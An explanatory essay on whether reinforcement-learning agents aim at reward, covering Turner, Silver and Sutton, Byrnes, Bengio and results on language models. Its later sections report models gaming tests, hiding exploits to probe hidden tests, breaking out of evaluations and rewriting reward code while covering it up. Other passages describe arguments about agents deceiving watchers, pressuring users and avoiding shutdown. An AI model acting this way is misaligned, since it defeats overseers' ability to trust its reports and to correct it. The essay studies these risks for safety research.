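Gwern is right about captured pieces and territory, since search corrects any estimate that leads to losing. But this doesn't separate winning from reward, because the two always coincide in these games. If a programmer changed the scoring routine so that losing scored +1, a program that searched to the end of the game would start losing on purpose, which meets Turner's definition. But it would never tamper with the computer's memory to record a +1, because its model contains only the board. AlphaZero pursues the reward function written into its search, and the physical signal plays no part in its plans.

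### When the network learns to learn

Gwern's other objection applies even to the policy-gradient methods that Turner had in mind. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the designer stops the training and then moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever, as Turner's account suggests.

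Now suppose the designer trains a network with a memory, gives it the record of past rewards as an input, and swaps the levers often during training. She then freezes the network's parameters and swaps the levers again. After a few failures, the network switches to the other lever without further training, so the policy-gradient method has produced a network that itself learns from reward.

A calculation shows what such a network would have to approximate. Suppose the good lever pays 90% of the time, the bad one pays 10% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that the levers have just been swapped. Each failure of the lever that had been good is nine times as likely if the levers have been swapped. After two failures in a row, the odds of a swap are (0.01 ÷ 0.99) × 9², or about 0.8 to 1, and after three they are about 7 to 1. So the best policy is to switch after the third failure.

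This example refutes any claim that a policy-gradient method can't produce a policy that tracks reward. It also fits the analysis of the two weights. The designer gave the network the reward as an input and kept changing which lever produced it, so reward was the only reliable sign of a good choice. Neither condition held for Turner's bin robot. Gwern noted that a short rule, which changes levers when recent rewards are low, could replace the network and use much less computation. A system that follows this rule responds to reward, but it might do nothing sensible when given a new way to get reward, so we shouldn't conclude that it aims at reward in general.

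In May 2023 another reader argued that the people who design reinforcement learning algorithms want systems that maximise reward, and that they keep the methods that score best. He expected a policy trained with a method built for high scores to look more like a maximiser than one trained with a method that was merely good enough for an experiment. Turner doubted that this pressure from researchers was strong enough to produce policies that care about reward. The sensor and pen examples suggest that whether it does depends on the tests researchers use. If a policy can score well on all of them by doing the tasks, choosing the highest scorer won't favour one that cares about reward.

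Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, took a position between the two sides. He suggested distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, and avoiding the phrase "the agent's target". He agreed that the policy's target needn't be reward. But he expected sufficiently intelligent policies to understand reward and often to seek it as a means to other ends, and he saw no sharp line between valuing something as a means and coming to value it for itself. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann list several kinds of goal a policy could have while earning high reward in training. It might pursue what a flawed reward favours, the feedback mechanism itself, or some feature of the training environment that happened to accompany reward. They treat aiming at reward as one possibility among several, and their argument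 that the result could be dangerous doesn't depend on which is most likely.

### One number with two jobs

Turner's second claim, that reward is a tool for teaching and not a measure of what is good, also raises a problem in the philosophy of mind. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, calls it the puzzle of reward. In standard theory, reward is both the signal that updates the agent and the quantity the agent tries to obtain. In people, something simple and innate, such as a response to sugar, seems right for the first role but wrong for the second, since people want to prove theorems and see their children do well.

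If reward is the innate signal, then science and love are only ways of getting more of it, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. If reward is instead the achievement of a person's goals, it is hard to explain how she acquired them, because acquiring a goal seems to be a kind of learning, and on this theory learning already requires a goal.

De Font-Reaulx answers that reward signals are evidence. In his account, the mind represents a quantity he calls basic value and tries to get as much of it as possible. A reward signal gives the mind information about how much basic value there is, as light on the retina gives it information about distance. Someone who knows that a button produces the signal artificially will disregard the signal, as she would a known optical illusion. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want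 it less, although she has received no new reward.

In his formal version, a hidden parameter fixes the basic value of each step, and the agent learns about it from the signals. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can still find the right values if the signals are correct on average. If a meal has a basic value of 1 and its taste gives a signal of 0 or 2 with equal probability, the agent's estimate will settle around 1. But if a doughnut has a basic value of 0.5 and its sugar always gives a signal of 2, the same method will settle on 2, and the agent will keep overrating doughnuts.

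Like Turner, de Font-Reaulx distinguishes the reward signal from what the agent aims at. But in his theory every motive aims at one fixed quantity, while in Turner's a network's aims are whatever training happened to produce. De Font-Reaulx's agent resembles Dewey's value learner, and he concludes that such an agent, if rational, wouldn't seize its reward. The policy-gradient update doesn't itself make a network represent basic value or treat reward as evidence of it, so a designer who wanted this protection would have to build it in or find a way to train it.

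### How the 2021 and 2022 claims fit together

Most of what "Reward is enough" claims is compatible with Turner's essay, because the two works are mostly about different things.

| Question | "Reward is enough" (2021) | Turner (2022) | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does maximising reward in a rich world require intelligence? | Yes | Doesn't discuss it | No |
| Can training on reward produce general intelligence? | Probably, with strong learners in rich environments | Assumes that it might | No |
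| Does training find the policy with the most reward? | Gives no guarantee | No, because real agents don't explore everything | Only if the conjecture needs the true maximum |
| What does the trained agent aim at? | Leaves it open in the main claim, but speaks of a "singular goal" | Mostly things that went with reward in training | Only with the looser wording |
| Does a reward express a goal? | Yes, for many goals | Better to treat it as a way of teaching | Partly |

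The disagreement in the last row is more about how to use rewards than about what is true. The theorems on the reward hypothesis give the conditions under which a reward ranks policies in the order the designer wants. Turner's point is that a network doesn't have access to the ranking, and may still learn the wrong thing from a reward that ranks policies perfectly. Silver and colleagues allow for some of this, since they accept that the reward an agent learns from may differ from the designer's goal.

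Turner at first saw a much sharper conflict. In the comments on his essay, he called the thesis of "Reward is enough" "just so wrong", and took the lack of protest from reinforcement learning researchers as a sign that they didn't understand his point. Ngo quoted the paper's abstract, which says that maximising reward is enough "to drive behaviour" with the attributes of intelligence. Ngo said this could be true whether or not the trained policy aims at reward. Turner reread the paper, said he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew the comment, though he still thought Sutton and his co-authors were missing the main point.

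This exchange is the clearest case of a safety writer connecting the 2021 paper with the belief that trained agents want reward, and Turner cited the paper to attack that belief. In his list, Yudkowsky argues from evolution instead, and Bengio, by Turner's account, relied on Cohen. Still, the paper's looser wording about what agents pursue could easily lead a reader to infer that trained agents want reward.

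The pebble collector in "Reward is enough" fits Turner's account better than the view he argued against, because it keeps collecting pebbles and never looks for a way to trigger the reward without them.

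## Learning from reward as a route to general intelligence, 2025 and 2026

Turner's essay doesn't refute the learning conjecture of 2021, because strong trial-and-error learners in rich environments might become generally intelligent whatever they end up aiming at. In April 2025 Silver and Sutton, two of the four people who made the conjecture, returned to it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a chapter for an MIT Press book. They predict a new generation of agents that will surpass people by learning mostly from their own experience.

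Silver and Sutton admit that most researchers had turned from reinforcement learning to models trained on human text. Reinforcement learning had mastered chess, Go and StarCraft II, where a simulator supplies the experience and the reward is exact, but its programs never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world. Models trained on human text did become general. Silver and Sutton think these models are nearing a ceiling, because developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model, and because that data doesn't contain what people haven't yet discovered, such as the proof of an unproved theorem.

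Their example of getting past this limit is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

### Streams and grounded rewards

Chatbots typically carry little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents that learn from a continuous "stream" of experience over months or years, accepting short-term losses for benefits that come much later. A health agent, for instance, could track someone's sleep and exercise through a winter and change its advice as it learns what works.

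Silver and Sutton also want rewards that are "grounded", meaning that they measure what an action led to. If an expert marks an agent's cake recipes just by reading them, the agent gets no extra reward for a recipe that is better than the expert realises. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward can reflect how good the recipe really is. Exam results, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material are grounded in the same way. People can still be involved when an agent learns from experience. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that people are part of that experience.

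Silver and Sutton suggest that agents should learn a model of the world, including a prediction of reward, and use that model to plan their actions. Turner has limited his essay to model-free methods, so it has little bearing on agents like these.

### Letting the user adjust the reward

The chapter cautiously describes "Reward is enough" as "an argument" that one grounded signal may be sufficient for broad intelligence. It concedes that it isn't obvious anyone would want to use an agent devoted to one signal. People want an AI they can steer towards goals they choose, which they couldn't do with the pebble collector.

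The solution that Silver and Sutton sketch has two levels of learning.

1. The user states a broad goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. A neural network takes in the agent's exchanges with the user and signals from the world, such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked. It outputs a single number, the reward.
3. The agent learns by trial and error to increase that number. This is the lower level.
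4. The user reports how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts the network, so that it combines the signals differently. This is the upper level.
5. The agent goes on learning from the new reward, and the user goes on giving feedback.

Suppose the reward is the user's step count in thousands plus their hours of sleep, and the agent is choosing between two plans for their day.

| Plan | Steps (thousands) | Sleep (hours) | Steps + sleep | Steps + 2 × sleep |
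|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run before dawn | 14 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Walk after supper | 9 | 8 | 17 | 25 |

The agent gets her up before dawn. After a week she says she is exhausted, and the upper level doubles the weight on sleep. The walk now scores higher, so the agent switches to it. The scheme is attractive because a little human data can direct a lot of learning. In this case, she complained once and the tracker supplied a reward every day. Silver and Sutton don't specify how the upper level should turn a complaint into new weights.

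In a footnote they offer another view, in which the user's feedback is the real objective and the network's output is an internal reward that helps the agent achieve it. Singh, Lewis and Barto used the same arrangement in their simulations of hunger and thirst, with fitness as the real objective. But they could try thousands of reward functions on simulated animals, and no animal could tamper with its fitness score. A health agent has only one user, and it can influence her feedback.

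Silver and Sutton see the scheme as a safety benefit. If a system told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the feedback could change its reward before it used up the planet. They also expect slow physical experiments, such as drug trials, to limit how fast AI can improve itself. But they accept that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which don't think in human terms may be harder to understand. They say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

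### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes, who had argued in 2021 that a songbird needs two rewards, answered within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that the most powerful AI will probably be reinforcement learning agents of this kind, but he thinks the plan for steering them would fail and produce agents indifferent to whether people live or die.

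Byrnes's first reason is specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, an agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. In the fitness example, that might record 100,000 steps while the user still gets her eight hours of sleep, so it would score higher than the evening walk whenever steps have a positive weight. The upper level could set the weight on steps to zero, but then only sleep counts, and the agent could drug her to make her sleep. Byrnes imagines an upper level that picks coefficients for 100 such signals. If every combination rewards something dangerous, he writes, the designer has built "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever method of choosing among the combinations doesn't help.

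If the user found her tracker on the paint shaker and complained, Byrnes argues, a capable agent would treat the complaint as something else to manage. If her feedback counts towards its reward, the agent can threaten her or change her until she gives better feedback. If it judges plans only by its current reward, it has a reason to stop her from changing that reward, because the new one would lead it to collect fewer steps. Feedback corrects an agent only while the user is free to give it and knows what the agent is doing.

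The snake pit is an argument by example, though. Byrnes invites anyone to write down a reward function and offers to explain how an agent could game it, but this doesn't prove that every reward function fails. His conclusion also depends on how capable the agent is. A program that can only send messages about exercise has no access to a paint shaker, so the two-level scheme might work quite well for it.

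Byrnes's second reason is that the agent may not pursue the reward function. In the designs he has in mind, the agent judges a plan by its value function, a learned estimate of future reward, and receives the reward only after it has acted. The estimate and the reward can differ for anything new. People often avoid an addictive drug they have never taken because they don't want to become addicts, although the drug would be highly rewarding. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the reward. Turner used a similar example to explain why an agent might leave its reward button alone. Byrnes also sees a warning for the designer, since an agent that alters its own reward to suit its existing aims is very hard to predict or correct. The reward can correct the agent's misjudgment after it acts, but that is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer.

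Byrnes argues that Silver and Sutton could build such impressive systems without solving these problems because they, like everybody else, use a simple loop. They train the agent, watch it, and if it does the wrong thing, switch it off and change the reward or the environment. For example, when a boat in the video game *Coast Runners* scores points by spinning in circles, the designer can reward it for passing waypoints instead. Byrnes expects the loop to keep working for a good while and to make a lot of money. It breaks down once an agent can foresee that its designers will switch it off if they dislike what they see. The agent will then plan to avoid being switched off, most simply by behaving well while they are watching. There might be warnings first, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but Byrnes thinks designers would train those away and believe they had solved the problem.

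This argument is a reason to distrust a good record with weaker agents, but it doesn't specify the level of ability at which the loop fails. It also assumes an agent whose aims already conflict with its designers' aims, so it depends on the two earlier arguments.

### Human data as a source of decency

Byrnes also asks why the language models of 2025 mostly seemed kind. Suppose an agent watches a man stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, but that doesn't make it want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Most people react differently, because they have an inborn wish to fit in with others, especially those they admire.

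Language models reach a similar result in a different way. A model that learns to predict polite replies also learns to produce them, because it writes by predicting the next word. Its politeness comes from the people who wrote its training text. An agent that learns from experience has no such connection between what it observes and what it does, so it would learn how kind people behave without wanting to be kind, unless something in its reward gave it that desire.

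Silver and Sutton treat human data mainly as a limit on ability. If Byrnes is right, human data has also done much to keep AI tolerable, and their programme would remove it without a replacement. He guesses that a suitable reward function exists, because people also learn from innate rewards and some of them are both capable and compassionate. But nobody knows how the human reward function produces compassion, and Byrnes says he has been working on that question without finding an answer.

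He considers a simpler remedy, rewarding the agent only for the next hour. Such an agent would have little reason to seize power, but it also couldn't pursue the long-term goals that were the point of a stream. He notes that other DeepMind researchers warn against strategies that people can't understand, in language strikingly similar to what Silver and Sutton use to recommend them.

### Would a faulty reward limit ability too?

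One reader of the essay was more hopeful, suggesting that perhaps nobody can build very capable agents until they have solved specification gaming, and that by then they will also have the tools to make agents safe. AlphaZero became superhuman in games, where the program can't cheat the rules. But in research or programming, an agent that games its reward produces papers that only look good and code that doesn't work.

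Byrnes answered that a company could get around the problem without solving it. It could give a person a reward button and tell her not to press it until she is sure she won't regret it. If the task is to earn a billion dollars, she waits until the money is in the bank and has the accounts checked. She doesn't need to understand how the agent earned the money, just as she can tell whether an umbrella keeps her dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would be very profitable until it was able to take the button from her.

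This reply holds only if a learner can cope with extremely rare rewards. The office robot failed to learn twenty movements in a row without a reward along the way, and founding a company takes many more steps than that. Byrnes accepts that nobody has invented an algorithm that can do this, but he expects someone to invent it on the way to general AI, since general AI would need it. So on this point Byrnes, though a critic, relies on the strongest version of the conjecture. His reader's hope for safety depends on reinforcement learning being harder to scale than its supporters believe.

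Byrnes and the reader also disagreed about using such agents for safety research. The reader thought that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one, so people could reward the agent for good work. Byrnes thought the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced them. Experts have argued about alignment for years, he said, so wrong arguments can evidently convince them. Neither persuaded the other. Another reader thought that patches would hold in every case anyone tested and fail in more extreme ones. Someone replied that the danger depends on how capable AI is when the patches fail, and is greatest after AI can automate AI research but before it can automate alignment research. The reader who had raised the point objected that this relies on companies learning from their failures, and said experience shows they don't.

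An agent that earns reward whenever somebody presses a button will probably come to want the button pressed. In a further exchange, a reader argued that this was unstable, because a slightly cleverer agent would notice that the button's wire leads to its own reward circuit and would start to care about that instead. Byrnes replied that the agent may know about the wire, but it would use its current values to judge a plan to cut into the wall, before that plan had ever produced reward. If it once tried the wire, its values would change and it would want to do it again. This is close to Turner's view, but Byrnes does not find it reassuring, because an agent that only wants the button pressed will still try to take control of it.

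### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from reward

The arguments so far concern agents that nobody has built. Developers train existing general systems in two stages, first to predict human text (pretraining) and then with rewards. This history doesn't fully fit either side's account. "Reward is enough" argued that learning from human data couldn't be enough for general intelligence, yet such data gave language models most of their breadth. The same models then improved a great deal when developers added reinforcement learning.

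The purest well-documented case of learning from reward is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without showing it any worked solutions at this stage. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer, which a program could check, and another for writing its reasoning in the required format. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network as the judge because it had found that the model might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

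The learning rule is a relative of the policy-gradient update in the previous section. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm scores each answer by

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

It then makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 4 are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

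This training raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking the model's most frequent answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. During training, its answers also grew longer and it began to go back and check its own steps, though nobody had shown it how in this phase. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's remark that a model needs only "the right incentives" to develop problem-solving strategies by itself.

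The rewards would have been useless without pretraining. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen. A network with random parameters writes gibberish, so this would happen on every problem. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has about a 93% chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. Pretraining on human text gave R1-Zero enough early successes to learn from, as the researchers' rough grasping routine had done for the robot arms.

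DeepSeek also compared reward with imitation in a smaller model. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on the same competition, while training it to copy solutions written by DeepSeek's larger R1 model brought it to 72.6%. The weaker model learned more by copying a stronger one than from its own experience, but R1 had gained part of its skill through reinforcement learning.

### New ability, or better use of the old?

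R1-Zero's gain could mean that reward taught the model new mathematics, or that the model could already solve these problems but did so only occasionally. Yang Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, also from April 2025. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

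The models trained on reward did better than the pretrained models they came from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the pretrained models caught up and usually overtook them when given dozens or hundreds of attempts. Training had made the models more reliable on problems the pretrained models could already solve, but they had lost the ability to solve some others.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. A pretrained model solves one problem on 30% of attempts and another on 2%. Training raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to 0, because correct answers to the second problem were too rare to be rewarded often. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. The pretrained model's chance of solving the second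 problem at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%.

Two replies followed within months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. This matters when a model gets many attempts, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen's team counted an attempt only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too, and found that the trained models then kept their lead at every number of attempts. The result depends on how accurately that model judged the reasoning.

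Researchers at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles. It solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at in every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. The starting model had already learned from R1's solutions, so here too learning from reward built on imitation.

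The dispute is partly about what "new" means. Someone who plays random legal moves in Go could, with enough attempts, play any game that AlphaGo Zero played, but nobody would say that the random player already had the program's skill. If a pretrained model finds a proof once in 200 attempts, training it with reward mostly makes it more reliable. If it would need 10²⁰ attempts, as in the kitchen door example, it is pointless to call the result an old ability. Yue and colleagues found that much of the gain in the models they tested was in reliability, while the Nvidia result suggests that longer training can add some new ability.

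These results are encouraging for the learning conjecture, but they support it only indirectly. Reward can greatly strengthen reasoning and produce habits, such as self-checking, that the designers didn't specify. But R1-Zero was already fairly general when the trial and error began, and its environment was a long list of problems with known answers.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would begin with random parameters and keep human text, recordings and demonstrations out of the training. Researchers would choose a simple reward, write down in advance which abilities they expected, and then examine a single trained agent on tasks it had never encountered. AlphaZero meets the first condition but not the last, because each trained copy knew only one game. Repeating the experiment with a different reward would test the further claim in "Reward is enough" (2021) that the abilities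 hardly depend on the choice of reward.

The hardest condition to define is the environment. If the designers fill it with puzzles ordered by difficulty, they are teaching the agent what they know, even without text. If it contains people who talk, the agent can learn from them, and Silver and Sutton would still call that experience. The strictest test would be a world without designed puzzles or people, where the agents would have to invent language rather than learn it from people.

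A success would be strong evidence for the conjecture, but a failure would be much weaker evidence against it, since its defenders could always say that the learner wasn't strong enough or the environment wasn't rich enough. A failure also wouldn't count against the main hypothesis of 2021, which doesn't depend on how anyone trains an agent.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that promises something like this test. It aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that works out the foundations of all knowledge for itself, as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round up to then, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring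 veterans from Google DeepMind*. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) noted that the company had no established product and that AlphaZero was the main model for the project.

Investors in Ineffable Intelligence describe its method in absolute terms. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia Capital promises "No pre-training. No imitation", only an agent that learns from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". In *The Superlearner*, Index Ventures expects the system to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond them. Both firms stand to profit if the company succeeds. How much the result shows about reward will depend on how much the builders put into the world where the agent learns.

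In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had six more "cofounders", and Kahn writes that three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat top players at StarCraft II. AlphaStar is an awkward precedent for a company that rejects imitation, because the program first learned by copying human games and only then by reinforcement.

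Sutton left Keen Technologies, video game pioneer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent can't learn everything beforehand and must keep correcting itself. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that their algorithms learn without storing or replaying data. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

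The lab shares its name with a design that Sutton had presented in 2025. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and keeps learning in all its parts. The agent also learns a separate step size for each learned weight, so that some parts of its knowledge can change quickly while others stay stable. It continually builds more abstract ideas from its experience.

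In 2025 Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a powerful enough foundation. But when he launched Oak Lab, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. If he is right about deep learning, nobody yet has the strong learner that the conjecture requires. That would explain why reinforcement learning alone hasn't produced general intelligence, but it would also mean that the conjecture has not yet had a real test.

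By early October 2026 neither company appears to have published an experiment of the kind described above, or a detailed account of how it will choose rewards. Silver's fullest public comment predates his company. In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, he suggested giving a system the overall goal of supporting human well-being and letting it learn from signs of distress and happiness. He added that he didn't want to claim "that we have the answers", and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Sutton has sounded less worried. In a talk, he asked whether people's fear of AIs that don't exist yet comes from the AIs or from our habit of expecting the worst of strangers. Byrnes replied that Sutton predicts what future agents will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can reason about their motives in the same way. He asked both men to write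 the reward function they have in mind in pseudocode so that others could look for flaws.

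## Evidence on whether trained language models pursue reward, 2024 to 2026

Reward now shapes a large part of a language model's training, so researchers can look for reward-seeking in real systems. The most visible evidence is cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* how Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's hidden tests contained. In August, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken out of another evaluation seemed mainly interested in how that evaluation's scorer worked.

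### What cheating leaves open

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and its reward depends on whether the program's output is correct in three unit tests. The model writes a program that recognises the three test lists and prints stored answers. This is specification gaming, and at least three kinds of agent would do it: one that aims at reward, one that aims at passing the tests, and one that has a habit of writing such programs because training strengthened it.

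| What drives the cheating | Choice between passing the tests for no reward and failing them for reward | The usual trick stops working, but an unfamiliar one would pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| An aim at reward | Fails the tests | Uses the new trick if passing still earns reward |
| An aim at passing the tests | Passes the tests | Uses the new trick |
| A learned habit | Does whatever the situation most resembles | Repeats the old trick |

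The middle column presents the same choice as the office robot's lever. An ordinary coding task doesn't offer this choice, because passing the tests earns the reward, so we would learn little about motive from more examples of stored answers.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some mention reward in it. Turner has pointed out that these mentions are ambiguous too. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AIs talk in its training text. It may also want reward as a means to something else. It has the motive he argued against in 2022 only if it values reward for its own sake.

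This cheating is usually called "reward hacking", which adds to the confusion. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a strict sense of the term, which is undesired behaviour that scores well under the reward function used in training. Someone who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether it meets that definition, let alone what the model was aiming at.

### Teaching a model to tamper

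In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an early Anthropic experiment on reward tampering, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, the model earned reward by agreeing with the user's politics. In a later one, it could edit a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers then gave it a task not used in training, where it could open and change the code that computed its reward.

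The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of these it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Turner gives the first model's figure as 8 in 33,000, which is close to the seven cover-ups but well below the 45 cases of tampering.

He takes the result as support for his view, since the model could reach the reward code in every trial but left it alone more than 99.8% of the time. Denison and colleagues stressed that the model sometimes edited the code even though it had never been rewarded for doing so. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

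Neither reading is strong evidence about motive. The researchers had instructed the model to think about its reward in a private scratchpad, which probably raised the rate. But a model from 2024 might have aimed at reward without realizing what editing the file would achieve.

### Bengio's case for tampering

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expect much more tampering from more capable agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they note that the computer storing a general agent's reward is part of the world the agent can act on. They then use the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne to argue that, under "mild assumptions", the policy with the highest long-term expected reward takes control of the reward mechanism.

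An agent could tamper with its reward even if it never tried to in training. Once it understands how reinforcement learning works, it may notice that each of its past successes ended with a high number in a certain place in memory, and conclude that it only has to write the number there. It would also earn more reward that way. If a request takes 20 steps and earns a reward of 1, then 1,000 steps of honest work earn 50, while writing a 1 into memory at every step earns 1,000. People would stop the agent if they noticed, so it has a reason to hide its intentions until they can no longer stop it.

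Bengio and colleagues compare this agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards it with fish. The grown bear realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hand and loses interest in doing tricks.

But the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, whereas a network with random parameters has no desire for reward, and whether training creates one is the question in dispute. Bengio and colleagues allow that a simple agent may merely associate high reward with doing what people ask. They call tampering the rational choice for an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously", and few people would disagree. They also call tampering the uniquely correct way to generalise from past rewards, but that is true only for an agent that, like the one in Cohen's paper, is trying to find out where its reward comes from.

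### What Turner withdrew

Turner wrote an essay in 2025 because people kept asking him whether reward hacking had proved him wrong. He answered that his claim had been about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, whereas what people had observed was almost entirely specification gaming. He admitted that he had nearly conceded the point before he remembered the difference.

He still holds that reward isn't by definition an agent's target, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. He still expects systems trained by reinforcement learning not to primarily pursue their reward signal, but he is less confident of this than he was in 2022.

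One of his old arguments does not apply to language models. He had reasoned that an aim at reward would have to take hold early in training, when the agent knows nothing about reward and so has no thoughts about it for training to strengthen. That may be true of a robot that starts with random parameters, but a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it gets its first reward. In the earlier example with two signals, this is like starting with a strong sensor signal, so training could give reward as much influence as rubbish, or more.

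Turner gives two further reasons for his lower confidence. Pretraining text describes many clever AIs that chase reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI may behave like them. He also thinks developers can give a language model whatever priorities they choose more easily than he once believed, and those priorities could include reward.

He then predicted that no one would publish a credible result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. To count against the prediction, the behaviour must come from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or demonstrations of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A second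 prediction is about whether such a result would also occur in a model that had never read about AI, or whether researchers could otherwise show that the training alone had caused it.

### A score in the prompt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put the reward into a language model's prompt in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, which borrows its title from Silver and his co-authors' paper. In one test, GPT-4.1 has to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. For 4, 4, 6 and 8, one answer is (8 − 6 + 4) × 4. The same model, with a different prompt, scores each step of an attempt from 0 to 3 for how likely it is to lead to 24. The researchers copy the attempt into the next prompt, with each score labelled "Reward", and ask for either a new approach or an improvement on the best attempts so far. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

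After 50 rounds, the model had found a correct answer to 90% of the 100 problems. Repeated sampling without this feedback reached 49%, even though the researchers used the true answer to pick the best sample. The method did worse when they removed the rewards. In another test, the model wrote abstracts for scientific papers published after its training data ended. Its score kept improving over 200 rounds, while repeated sampling soon levelled off.

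So a language model can use a reward as information and improve without further training, much like the network that learned to switch levers. But the prompt also asked it to improve, and a model that doesn't pursue reward could use the scores to follow that instruction. To test whether the model pursues reward, the researchers would have to separate the reward from the instruction, for example by leaving the rewards in the prompt and asking for an answer that scores lower.

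### When the instruction and the reward disagree

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar experiment by another group of researchers on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The prompt asks for an even number, while a separate field hints that odd numbers earn the reward. The researchers compared the released model with two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). Both came from reinforcement learning meant to make o3 more capable, before OpenAI trained it for safety.

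The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model did, regardless of how the researchers worded the instruction. It didn't follow the hint when they called the field "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't reacting to just any conspicuous clue. It also worked out a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read. Telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned, or that a person would read its reasoning, didn't completely stop it from following the hint. The model often treated the warning about a human reader as a bluff.

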